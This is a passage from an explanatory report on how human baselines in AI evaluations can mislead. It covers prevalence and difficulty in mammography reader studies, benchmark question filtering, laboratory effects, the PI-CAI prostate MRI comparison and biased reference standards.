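The other two studies analyzed the same chest X-ray experiment, so the three studies cover only two experiments. Prevalence in the X-ray experiment ranged from 2% to 28%, and the 14 readers' AUC did not change significantly across that range. Their confidence ratings did change, but the review's text and table give different directions for the change. Neither analysis included sensitivity. Half of the 12 studies in the review used test sets in which at least 50% of cases were abnormal, far above the X-ray experiment's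 maximum of 28%.

The best evidence now comes from Gallas, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, who varied prevalence and difficulty separately. They took mammograms of women with dense breasts from a large American screening trial and built five reader studies, each with 20 radiologists. Three used mostly ordinary mammograms for the women without cancer. The other two used almost only those that had led the trial's radiologists to ask for more tests. The investigators told the radiologists roughly what mix to expect. These are the results for digital mammograms:

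| Share of women with cancer | Women without cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (the original trial) | As in screening | 57% | 91% | 0.78 |
| 10.6% | Mostly ordinary | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| 26.6% | Mostly ordinary | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| 45.6% | Mostly ordinary | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |
| 26.1% | Almost all suspicious | 71% | 41% | 0.65 |
| 45.2% | Almost all suspicious | 75% | 36% | 0.63 |

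In the three studies with mostly ordinary mammograms, sensitivity rose by 7 points and specificity fell by 8 as cancer became more common, while the AUC barely changed. We would expect this if the radiologists had lowered their threshold. Each of these figures has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but film mammograms showed a similar pattern.

At a prevalence of about 26%, making the test harder by replacing ordinary cases from healthy women with suspicious-looking ones left sensitivity about the same but cut specificity by 18 points and the AUC by 0.07. The AUC is fairly robust to prevalence but not to difficulty, so an AUC from a test full of hard cases is not comparable with one from a test of ordinary cases.

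The largest gap in the table is between the trial and the reader studies, and reweighting hardly narrows it. About 1 in 12 women without cancer had a suspicious mammogram in the trial, compared with about 1 in 9 in the study with 26.6% cancer. Correcting for this difference raises the study's specificity by less than one point, from 59% to just under 60%, compared with 91% in the trial. The remaining 31 points must come mostly from a change in the readers' behavior. Prevalence is one likely cause, but the study radiologists also had no earlier mammograms to compare and no real patients to worry about. The next section covers such laboratory effects.

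Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at close to normal prevalence. Over nine months they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the daily work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, which raised the share of cancers there from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting and missed 12%. False alarms were more common in that sitting, at 27% compared with 20%, though this difference was not significant. The radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment, so prevalence may not be the only cause. Evans and colleagues explain that nobody has run the ideal version because doctors in a clinic would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory study at 1% would require them to read thousands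 of normal images.

Health Imaging's *Radiology*, however, reports a study that found no evidence that expecting more disease affected expert radiologists' interpretative skills. But readers can change their threshold without becoming more or less skilled. Together, the experiments make a shift in threshold likely, at least in mammography, but they give only a rough idea of how much the threshold differs between a screening clinic and a test in which half the cases are cancers.

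### What this does to a comparison with AI

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study shows how much the choice of setting can matter. They had the original screening results for 758 women and asked three other radiologists to read the same mammograms without telling them how many showed cancer. The AI used a threshold that an earlier study had set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. In both human rows of the table, a case counts as flagged if either of two readers marked it.

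| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists in ordinary screening | 64% | 96% |
| Two radiologists in the enriched study | 84% | 67% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The AI's sensitivity was 5 percentage points higher than the original radiologists' at the same specificity. It was 15 points lower than the study radiologists', but the AI had far fewer false alarms. With a 5-point margin, the AI would pass a non-inferiority test of sensitivity against the original radiologists and fail it against the study radiologists, although the women, the images and the AI's answers are identical. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realized how common cancer was and adjusted without meaning to. The study radiologists were also different people from the original readers and had less information about the patients, which may explain some of the difference.

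For a decision about screening, the original readings are the better baseline. If only an enriched study is available, investigators can compare the AI's sensitivity with the humans' at the humans' specificity, or compare AUCs, but neither comparison establishes how the AI would perform at the threshold a hospital will use.

Prevalence may also have contributed to the AI's large lead in specificity in the 2023 PERFORMS comparison. More than half of the 120 examinations included a cancer, and people taking a test known for difficult cases have good reason to be suspicious. The deliberately difficult cases probably lowered the human readers' specificity too, and we can't separate the two effects using the published results.

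### Selection that favors one side

How a test set's cases were selected can also give one side an advantage. In cancer screening, the most common method is to collect cancers that radiologists found. Cushnan and colleagues assembled a representative set of British mammograms with 526 cancers. The original screening had caught 253 of them, another 84 came to light between screening rounds, and 189 were found at the next round.

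If investigators kept only the 253 cancers that screening caught, the original screening process would have a sensitivity of 100%, and no AI could beat it. If they kept only the 273 it missed, its sensitivity would be zero, and any AI that found one cancer would beat it. New readers would score between these extremes, but cancers that one pair of radiologists noticed are probably easier for other radiologists too. Cushnan and colleagues therefore recommend including each type of cancer in the proportion in which it occurs, which requires years of follow-up. The choice would have mattered in their study because the AI missed some cancers that screening had caught and recalled some women whose cancers both human readers had missed.

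Leaving out images that the software cannot process favors the AI. The product that Cushnan and colleagues tested was not designed for women with implants or previous breast surgery, or for examinations with more or fewer than four images, but radiologists have to read those too. Google's AI could not process the mammograms of 8.7% of women. If those mammograms contained the same share of all cancers, an AI that found 90% of the cancers in the images it could process would find only 82% of the total. A hospital that sends rejected images to a radiologist will not necessarily miss those cancers, but investigators should report how many images the software rejected and which patients they came from.

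The AI also has an advantage if the test images resemble the ones it was trained on. Cushnan and colleagues excluded every woman whose images the AI's maker had already received. Even with new patients, the AI may perform better on images from the same hospitals and scanners as its training data than on images from elsewhere.

Reusing a test set creates a similar problem, because developers who see the results can adjust their software to suit it. FDA discourages reuse after further training. If a company wants to reuse cases, the agency recommends a small fixed limit on how often each one appears, a log of every access, and a "firewall" that lets developers see only summary results. It also wants separate results for the old and new cases, since a much better score on the old ones would suggest that the software had become tuned to them.

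General AI models learn from so much text that their developers may find it hard to rule out overlap with a public test. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Models given only a bug's description identified the file containing it far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects, which suggests they had memorized parts of the benchmark's code.

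Investigators can also select cases by how well the AI does on them. FDA allows and even encourages companies to enrich a study with cases that clinicians find challenging, which it calls stress testing. But it advises against choosing cases based on the software's performance. Otherwise, a company could fill its study with cases the software gets right. Some developers of AI benchmarks do the reverse and keep the questions that models get wrong.

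### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, contributed by nearly 1,000 experts. The organizers tried each question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model got it right (University of Sydney, 2026). According to ScienceBlog's *AI Scores 3% on the Hardest Test Humans Could Write* (2026), the organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts by AI models. About 13,000 questions stumped the models well enough to go to expert review, and 2,500 of those made it into the exam. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%.

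Those scores are now history, but people often misread them even at the time. They did not mean that models could answer only 3% of the difficult questions that experts thought of, since the organizers had removed the ones that models could answer. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a model and a group of experts each answer 70% of a large pool of questions correctly, and that they make unrelated mistakes. If we keep only the questions the model got wrong, it will score close to zero on them while the experts still score 70%. The selection alone has turned a tie into a gap of 70 points. (It also tends to keep questions with faulty answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly gets marked wrong.)

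The filter also exaggerates progress. A later model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would score much higher than the models the organizers used to choose the questions. Some of the early improvement in scores probably came from this. The filter was reasonable for building a test that models had not already mastered, but it makes the exam a poor measure of how far those models were behind experts.

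Scores have since risen a great deal. GPT-5 had the highest score in Byford, *AIs fail 'Humanity's Last Exam' on the cutting edge of human knowledge*, at 25.3%. In July 2026, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* put frontier models at about 20% to 40%, and the best models released since then may well score higher.

### GPQA

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions and other experts checked them. The most widely used part, Diamond, contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled people from other fields answered wrongly.

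Keeping only the questions that experts answered correctly favors the experts. Suppose an expert has a 95% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a pool and a 35% chance for each question in the other half. An average expert scores 65% on the pool. If we keep only the questions that two experts both got right, about 88% of the remaining questions will be of the easier kind, and a new expert will score about 88% on them. The two original experts score 100% because their answers determined which questions stayed, so their score would be useless as a human baseline. Even the new expert's score is a poor measure of how experts do on unfiltered questions.

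It makes sense to select questions that experts agree on, because agreement is evidence that a question has a clear right answer. But a fair comparison needs new experts who answer the same questions as the model.

According to Margondai and colleagues, experts scored 65% when GPQA came out in 2023, and the best model scored 39%. The experts' score rises to 74% if we discount mistakes they recognized afterwards. The adjusted score helps in judging how many questions are sound, but using it as a baseline favors the humans unless models get the same allowance.

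Models passed the expert scores on GPQA within about a year, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7% in December 2024. The selection of questions favored the experts, so it cannot explain why the models overtook them and, if anything, makes the result more convincing. Prior exposure to the questions is a more plausible objection, because GPQA has been public for years.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. To estimate how long each task takes a person, METR relies largely on the attempts in which people succeeded.

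Suppose five programmers try a task. Three finish it, in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours. But if the other two would eventually have finished, the median time for all five is 4 hours. A model that completes this task gets credit for 2.9 hours of human work instead of 4, so counting only successful attempts tends to make a model's time horizon too short.

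The bias is probably largest for long tasks, where more people give up, and those tasks matter most for the strongest models. It could make progress look slower than it is. The comparison is also uneven because the human times come only from people who succeeded, while the model's record includes its failures. Judging whether a model is as reliable as a programmer would also require knowing how often the programmers failed.

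Margondai and colleagues report that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The trend is much too large to result from selecting successful attempts, especially since that selection works against the models. But it was measured mainly on software and research engineering tasks, and a model with a one-day horizon on those may have a much shorter one on other work. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis in which the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are only about a quarter as long as those it completes half the time.

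## The conditions under which humans are tested

A human baseline can mislead even when investigators choose the right people and the right cases. A radiologist at work can look up a patient's earlier scans, ask a colleague, and come back to a worrying case later. In a study, the same radiologist may not be able to do any of this, and no patient will suffer from a wrong answer. The laboratory effect is the difference between people's performance on a task in a study and at work. Suppose radiologists find 90% of cancers at work but only 84% in a study, and an AI finds 86%. The AI will look better than the radiologists in the study, although it misses four more cancers in every hundred than they do at work.

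### The same mammograms, read twice

The most direct way to measure the effect is to have radiologists reread mammograms from their own clinical work. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) did this with nine experienced radiologists. Each read a set that mixed these mammograms with others that none of the nine had seen, and the study compared the new recommendations with the original ones. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and they differed less from one another there (p < 0.01).

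The second result affects claims about how many radiologists an AI outperforms. If radiologists' performance varies less at work than in a reader study, an AI slightly better than their average outperforms more of them than the study suggests, and an AI slightly worse outperforms fewer.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Screening Mammography*. Ten expert readers from the New South Wales screening program each reread 200 mammograms from their own work over the previous five years. They worked either in their own clinic or in a laboratory that imitated it, and some of those in the laboratory had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

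The investigators measured agreement between the old and new readings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when two readings rank the cases identically and 0.5 when they are unrelated. When readers had the earlier mammograms, W was 0.72 in the clinic and 0.73 in the laboratory, but a W of 0.72 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.44. Five other experts read one of the sets twice under identical conditions, and W between each expert's two readings was 0.77, a correlation of 0.54. So a test reading agreed with the clinical reading almost as closely as it agreed with a repeat test reading.

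Readers' sensitivity tended to be higher in the test than at work, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same, because each comparison involved five readers. With so few, an exact version of the statistical test that Soh and colleagues used cannot give a p-value below 0.06, even if all five do better in the test.

The choice of cases may explain some of the increase. The investigators meant each set to include ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical sensitivity at 50%. Misses at work were much rarer than that, and the investigators could not find enough for five of the ten sets. Some misses are lapses that a reader would not repeat, so sensitivity would tend to rise on a second reading wherever it took place. The five other experts found 70% of the cancers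 in a set with this mix.

### What the study takes away

Soh and colleagues think the two studies disagree because of the information available to readers. Gur and colleagues' radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In an older study that also found higher sensitivity in the clinic, readers there had ultrasound and magnified images that the test left out. Soh and colleagues kept the information as similar as they could, and the radiologists' disadvantage in the laboratory disappeared.

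This explanation fits their own results. Readers' ratings differed most from their clinical ones when the earlier mammograms were missing, although different readers took part in that condition, which may have contributed to the gap. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* notes that earlier studies mostly found that prior mammograms reduce false alarms without changing how many cancers radiologists detect. A study that withholds them is therefore likely to understate human specificity, which may partly explain why radiologists in the enriched American reader studies called back so many healthy women.

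The room seems to matter much less. Soh and colleagues found no significant difference between readers' ratings in the clinic and in the laboratory when the information was the same. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of Australian test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' workplaces and found no significant difference overall. Different people read in the two places, but a large effect would probably have shown up in 562 readings.

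A test also removes some constraints of the job. Australian standards ask screening clinics to recall no more than about 10% of women at a first examination and 5% at later ones, but nobody enforces such a limit in a study. Readers who know they are being studied may also take more care, and prevalence effects can lower their threshold for recall. The laboratory effect can therefore go in either direction, because missing information tends to make readers worse, while extra care or a lower threshold can make them find more cancers than they do at work.

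### One AI and two human baselines

PI-CAI (Prostate Imaging: Cancer AI) shows how much the choice of test conditions can affect a verdict. It was an international competition to build software that detects prostate cancer on MRI scans, followed by a comparison with radiologists. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, combined the five best entries into one system, trained it on about 9,000 scans and tested it on 1,000 others. It had to detect clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer aggressive enough that doctors would not want to miss it. The correct diagnoses came from biopsies, surgery and at least three years of follow-up.

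The first human baseline came from a reader study of 62 radiologists from 20 countries, who had a median of seven years' experience with prostate MRI. Each read about 100 of 400 scans drawn from the test set. The radiologists and the AI both had the patient's age, prostate size and blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA). The radiologists did not have the rest of the patient's history and could not consult anyone.

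The second baseline was the original radiology report on each of the 1,000 scans. *PI-CAI Challenge* (Sayyid and Klaassen, 2024), a discussion of the paper by two urologists, attributes these reports to 18 radiologists at the participating hospitals. The radiologists had the patient's history and could discuss difficult cases with colleagues.

Radiologists rate prostate scans from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more normally leads to a biopsy. The table compares the AI with both groups at that cutoff.

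| Human baseline | Scans | Human sensitivity | Human specificity | AI's specificity at about the same sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 radiologists in a study | 400 | 89.4% | 57.7% | 79.1% |
| Original readings in practice | 1,000 | 96.1% | 69.0% | 68.9% |

The AI outperformed the radiologists in the reader study, with an AUC of 0.91 against their 0.86 and a confidence interval for the difference that began at 0.02. At the same rate of cancer detection, the radiologists would have sent about 113 of the study's 267 men without significant cancer for a biopsy, and the AI about 56. This 21-point lead in specificity disappeared when the AI was compared with the original readings.

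The AI's AUC was slightly higher on the full set of 1,000 scans, at 0.93. But its specificity is lower in the second row because the investigators had to lower its threshold to match the doctors' much higher sensitivity in practice.

### Why a near-tie failed the test

The investigators set a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points. The AI's specificity was 0.1 points lower than that of the original readings, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −4 points, so the AI met the usual confidence-interval criterion for non-inferiority. But the paper's abstract says that non-inferiority was "not confirmed", and gives the AI's lower specificity as the reason.

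The likely explanation is an additional condition. Sayyid and Klaassen report that the investigators would conclude non-inferiority only if the lower limit was above −5 points and the test statistic, here the difference in specificity, was above zero. The AI met the first condition but missed the second by a tenth of a point.

This tenth of a point is a single patient. Hall's *MRI-Based AI Model Facilitates 50 Percent Reduction in False Positives* (2024) gives positive and negative predictive values for the 1,000 scans. These imply that about 670 of the men had no significant cancer, so each false positive lowers specificity by 0.15 points. Anindo Saha also attributed the failure to "one false positive more" in an interview with UroToday, *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025). He put the shortfall at half a percentage point, which would be about three patients,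 but the published figures fit a shortfall of one.

The additional condition makes this a strange non-inferiority test. The interval extended about 4 points on each side of the estimate, so any AI with an estimate above zero would also have had a lower limit above −5, and the margin could hardly have affected the result. An AI exactly as good as routine practice would fail about half the time, however many patients the study included, which defeats the purpose of a margin. Still, the investigators had specified their analysis in advance, and they were right to report the failure instead of dropping a condition that the AI had narrowly missed.

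A British study of a different product shows how much the rule matters. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* compared the software with original readings by radiologists supported by a multidisciplinary team. The AI's AUC was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.95, but the study allowed a difference of 10% and classed the AI as non-inferior. It passed despite trailing by 4 points of AUC, even though another AI had failed by trailing by 0.1 points of specificity.

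### Is "comparable" a fair description?

Saha and colleagues describe their AI as "comparable to the standard of care". The interval supports this if "comparable" means that the AI's specificity is at most about 4 percentage points lower at the same sensitivity. The radiologists raised about 310 false alarms per 1,000 men without significant cancer, and the data rule out more than about 350 for the AI. Many claims that an AI matches doctors rest on much weaker evidence.

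However, someone who reads only the word "comparable" would not know that the AI failed the study's own criterion. The abstract reports the failure, but Saha's announcement on the competition's website, *Primary Outcomes Published in The Lancet Oncology* (2024), uses "comparable" without mentioning the failure. Sayyid and Klaassen go further and call the result non-inferior, which is correct by the usual rule but not by the one they had just described. The headline of *AI better detects prostate cancer on MRI than radiologists*, published by Radboudumc, the hospital where Saha works, is true only of the radiologists in the reader study.

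The investigators set the AI's threshold using the same scans they tested it on, so a hospital might not reproduce their figures. The matched thresholds in the 2023 PERFORMS study have the same limitation.

### What could explain the gap between the two baselines

In a passage that Hall quotes, Saha and colleagues suggest three reasons why the radiologists in practice did better. They had the patient's history, including earlier PSA levels, scans and biopsies. They could also consult colleagues, and they were familiar with how their own hospital performs the scans.

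All three are plausible, but the study cannot show how much each contributed, because the two groups were also made up of different people. The original readers worked at specialist centers, while the study's radiologists came from 45 centers elsewhere. The original readings also helped determine which men had biopsies, and so affected the reference results used to score everyone. Prevalence effects are a less convincing explanation here than in breast screening. A third of the men in the reader study had significant cancer, compared with about a quarter in the whole dataset, a much smaller difference than that between a screening clinic and an enriched test.

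Some conditions in the reader study favored the radiologists, and others favored the AI. The radiologists saw an additional set of images, taken after an injection of contrast dye, that the AI did not have. The study's original plan, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists at Prostate Cancer Detection in MRI*, proposed comparing the AI with radiologists who read only the shorter scan, without the contrast images. The radiologists did this reading first, but the main analysis used their second reading, which included those images. However, the AI had trained on scans from three of the four hospitals that supplied the test scans, and none of the 62 radiologists worked at any of the four. The AI also averaged the outputs of five systems, while each radiologist worked alone.

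Two comparisons of other prostate software with routine readings, the British study and *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, also failed to show an overall lead for AI. The second covered 959 men, 86.5% of whom had significant cancer. The AI had lower sensitivity than the radiologists (91.3% compared with 96.0%) but higher specificity (37.2% compared with 20.9%). Both studies involved different products and patients from PI-CAI, so they don't prove that better conditions explain the radiologists' results there. But they are a reason to doubt that AI that outperforms radiologists in a study will also do so in practice.

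The PI-CAI team has since changed its approach. In *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) plan to test a newer AI on 2,010 men from 12 countries. Their main analysis will test whether the AI agrees with the final diagnosis at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, with a margin of 5 points. They chose this over testing non-inferiority to the original readings because most men with a negative scan never have a biopsy, so nobody knows how many cancers those readings missed. They also consider an average radiologist more relevant to widespread use than the particular radiologists who took part in a trial.

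The plan is to estimate the radiologists' agreement from the same 62 readers, who had no patient history or colleagues to consult. The final diagnoses come from doctors who had both. The plan includes adjustments for how common cancer is and how much the readers agree with one another, but these cannot restore the missing information. If the laboratory effect made the 62 radiologists less accurate, it will also make the new test easier for the AI. A secondary analysis will compare the AI's accuracy with that of the original readings, which may be more useful to a hospital.

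### Doctors without search, and engineers against the clock

Most human baselines for general AI models come only from a test, with no equivalent of PI-CAI's original readings. In Microsoft's 2025 study of extreme cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for example, the AI system scored 60 points higher than physicians who could not use search engines or consult colleagues.

Doctors were restricted from searching for good reason, because the cases are published and they could look up the answers. But a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so taking away the doctors' references does not make the comparison fair. Microsoft's system also used software to organize the model's work on each case, while the physicians worked without their usual support. A fairer test would let doctors search medical references but block the journal's own case reports, and would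 check whether the model had seen the cases in training.

These restrictions probably don't explain all of the AI's lead. Even if references and colleagues had doubled the physicians' score to 40%, the system would still have been at least 40 points ahead. But we can't tell how large the lead would be over doctors working normally, and specialists might have narrowed it further.

The time limit can even determine whether AI or humans score higher. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. Margondai and colleagues report that the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

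Those figures describe the agents of 2024, and models can now often complete much longer tasks, but time limits still affect the comparison. A person may spend much of a two-hour session reading the instructions and getting the code to run, while an agent can start trying solutions within minutes. A short limit therefore mostly rewards a fast start. If the real job takes a week, the 32-hour result is more relevant, though even 32 hours may be too short.

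The conditions for testing AI on International Mathematical Olympiad problems became fairer as the systems improved. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the time limit for human contestants. Comparing only the scores would understate the improvement, because the second system also had much less help and time.

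### Human scores of 100% that nobody measured

Some researchers compare AI systems with humans without testing any humans. Margondai and colleagues include a chart in which humans score 100% on two benchmarks, one of office work in a simulated software company and one of household tasks for robots. They explain in a note that they set the figure at 100% because people routinely perform these tasks. The best AI agents completed about 30% of the office tasks, and robots succeeded at 12% of the household tasks.

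Showing that people can do a task doesn't show that they succeed every time. When developers tested the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 on people, essentially every puzzle was solved by at least some participants, so one could put the human score at 100%. But only 62% of the 13,405 recorded attempts succeeded. An AI that solved 80% of the puzzles would be 20 points below the first figure and 18 points above the second.

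People scored 92% on GAIA, even though its developers describe the questions as conceptually simple for humans. Office workers also misread instructions, forget attachments and run out of time, so they would probably score below 100% on the simulated company's tasks.

An assumed human score does little harm when the AI is far behind. Robots that succeed at 12% of household tasks are much worse than people, whether people succeed at 85% or 100%. The assumption becomes misleading as the AI improves, because no system can beat a baseline of 100%, and one that reached 95% would appear to fall short of humans even if the average person managed 90%. We also can't calculate a confidence interval for a score that nobody measured. Charts that use an assumed score should label it as an assumption or leave it out.

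### What a fair match covers

A mismatch in any of six conditions can change the result, and each can favor either side.

| Condition | Example that favors the AI | Example that favors the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Doctors see a scan without the patient's history | Radiologists see earlier mammograms that the software cannot use |
| Tools | Doctors may not search, while the AI has specialized software | Programmers can look things up online and the model cannot |
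| Time | Both get two hours for a task that normally takes days | The AI has to stop while it is still making progress |
| Practice | Developers tune the AI on similar questions, while people see the format for the first time | Experts have done the same kind of task for years and the AI gets one untested prompt |
| Pay | People get a fixed fee however well they do | People get a large bonus for the best score |
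| Attempts | Evaluators count the best of several AI answers but a person's only one | Evaluators compare the AI's average run with the best human attempt |

In the 2019 comparison of an AI with 101 radiologists, the AI did worse than the best radiologist in every dataset. According to Physics World's *artificial intelligence versus 101 radiologists*, the investigators suggested that this might be because the radiologists had additional information, such as earlier mammograms, for most cases. If so, some of the best radiologists' lead came from this extra information rather than from skill at reading mammograms.

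The number of attempts can greatly affect the comparison. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it will solve the problem at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time. A programmer who succeeds 80% of the time on a single attempt would then seem worse than the model. Counting the best of five is reasonable if something can identify the correct answer in real use, such as a set of software tests. If only the answer key can identify it, a user could not benefit from the other four attempts.

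Practice and pay get less attention. Readers in medical studies get practice cases beforehand, so they at least don't lose points by misunderstanding the rating scale. People who take an AI benchmark need the same practice. A fixed fee gives participants little reason to recheck a doubtful answer. A bonus for accuracy helps, though no payment reproduces the responsibility of treating a real patient. Evaluators should report what participants earned and how much they practiced, so others can judge whether the human score reflects a serious effort.

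Comparisons of time and cost also need to include the same steps for people and models. Margondai and colleagues discuss a popular claim that models complete the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work from 44 occupations, about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. That comparison includes only the cost of running the model, not the time people spend specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of their work.

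### When identical conditions are unfair

One objection to making conditions identical is that neither humans nor AI systems work under such conditions in practice. A radiologist wouldn't choose to work without a patient's history, and a hospital wouldn't limit its software to the time a person takes. Some conditions also can't be made identical. Evaluators can take away a doctor's textbooks but can't easily remove what a model learned from the same textbooks in training.

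The objection is right when the test is meant to decide whether to use a system. A hospital that wants to replace a radiologist needs to know how its radiologists perform with everything they normally have, and how the AI performs with what the hospital will give it. For hospitals like the ones in PI-CAI, the original readings are therefore the better baseline. The doctors had more information than the AI, but that information is part of the service patients would lose if the AI replaced them.

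Evaluators still have to test each side under the conditions it would have in practice. The PI-CAI system needed an average of 30.5 minutes per scan on typical cloud hardware. A hospital that could not support this would have to test the faster version it planned to use. The human conditions also have to match the place where the AI will be used. Patients at a clinic with one radiologist and no specialist colleagues would not otherwise receive the standard of care of a large teaching hospital. The radiologists in the reader study may be a closer match for such a clinic, though even a lone radiologist would normally have the patient's history.

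Identical conditions are more useful for finding out why one side did better. If radiologists and an AI see the same images and facts, a difference in their scores shows which side interprets that material more accurately. A developer could use this to decide whether to improve the AI's reading of images or give it access to patient records. Investigators should run both comparisons when they can, preferably with the same doctors and patients. PI-CAI came close to this, but its two human groups were different people, so its results cannot separate the value of patient history and colleagues from the skill of the radiologists who had them.

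## Who decides the right answer

Even under ideal conditions, the scores of doctors and an AI depend on the reference standard, the evidence that investigators take as the truth about each case. A biopsy can show that an AI was right about whether a woman has cancer when every radiologist was wrong. But if the reference standard is a radiologist's opinion, the AI counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with that radiologist, even when it has found a real tumor.

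### Reference standards, from most to least independent

| Reference standard | Example | How the humans in the comparison can still affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy and long follow-up | Pathology results over the three years after a mammogram | Their readings influence who gets a biopsy |
| Later outcomes | A cancer diagnosis between screening rounds | Their decisions change the patient's treatment, and other doctors must notice the disease |
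| A panel's consensus | Four cardiologists vote on whether a heart scan is usable | Panel members share their training and habits, and may be the same people |
| One expert's label | One cardiologist grades the same scan | The label contains all of that person's mistakes |

This ranking is by independence, which is not the same as accuracy. A careful panel may be right more often than a crude outcome measure. For some questions, such as whether an image is clear enough to use, expert opinion may be the best evidence available.

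The British study by Cushnan and colleagues used the most independent kind of standard. It counted a woman as having cancer if pathology confirmed it within 39 months of her mammogram, long enough to cover the three-year gap between British screening rounds. Some of those cancers may have been invisible at first, but the AI and the human readers had the same chance to detect them.

Even this standard could credit the AI with a right answer reached for the wrong reason. The AI's maker did not want to disclose which part of the image the software had flagged as suspicious, so the investigators couldn't tell whether it was the tumor that doctors later found or a harmless spot elsewhere.

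### When only some cases get a biopsy

Verification bias arises when a test's result affects who gets the examination that establishes the truth. Suppose 100 women in a screening program have cancer. Radiologists and an AI each flag 80 of them, but only 68 are the same women. Doctors then biopsy only the women the radiologists flagged.

| | Biopsies only for women the radiologists flagged | Full knowledge of who has cancer |
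|---|---|---|
| Known cancers | 80 | 100 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 100% | 80% |
| AI's sensitivity | 85% | 80% |
| Real cancers counted as AI false alarms | 12 | 0 |

The two are equally good at finding cancer, but incomplete verification makes the AI's measured sensitivity 15 points lower. Follow-up reduces this error but may not remove it. If doctors later diagnose half of the cancers that the radiologists missed, including 6 of the 12 that only the AI saw, the radiologists' measured sensitivity becomes 89% and the AI's 82%. The cancers that remain undiagnosed still count as healthy cases.

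A trial can also order further examination of cases the AI flags, but who makes the final decision can affect the results. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists decided, so if they dismissed a cancer that the AI had flagged, nobody would confirm it unless it showed up later. The trial's figure for cancers found by AI alone may therefore be somewhat too low.

Investigators can also examine a random sample of the people nobody flagged. If they examine one in ten and find two cancers, they can estimate that the whole group contains about 20, though an estimate from two cases is very imprecise. Random biopsies of apparently healthy women would be unethical, so investigators would have to use a less invasive test, such as an MRI.

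### The ceiling set by expert labels

When experts supply the answer key, a perfect AI can score below a human. Suppose two experts answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is right on 90%, and both are wrong on 8%. If the first expert's answers are the key, a perfect AI scores 90%, but the second expert scores 96% because the key also counts the 8% they both got wrong as correct.

| | Share of cases | Perfect AI agrees with the first expert? | Second expert agrees with the first? |
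|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts right | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| Only the first expert right | 2% | Yes | No |
| Only the second expert right | 2% | No | No |
| Both experts wrong | 8% | No | Yes |

If the first expert's answers are the reference standard, the perfect AI scores 90% and the second expert scores 96%. The second expert scores higher because answers that repeat the first expert's errors are marked correct. The AI would be reported as 6 points "below expert level", although it made no mistakes and the second expert was wrong on one case in ten.

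If the first expert's answers are the answer key and 90% of them are right, an exact copy of that expert would get the highest possible score, 100%, with a true accuracy of only 90%. An AI that scored 97% would appear "superhuman" because it beat the second expert, but it must have repeated the first expert's answer on at least 7 of every 10 cases that the first expert got wrong. Its true accuracy would be between 87% and 93%. An AI that scored 90% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%.

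When one expert's answers are the reference standard, "below expert level" can mean only that the AI agrees with that expert less than a colleague does, and "superhuman" only that it agrees more. Neither result shows whether the AI or the expert is better at the task.

Using a panel's majority vote as the right answer, rather than one expert's judgment, raises the score a perfect AI can get. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and, unlike most real experts, make unrelated errors, their majority vote is right about 97% of the time. A perfect AI would then score about 97%, while another expert of the same ability would score about 88%. This could support a claim that the AI is better than an individual expert, but the AI could not beat the panel, because the panel's answers are right by definition.

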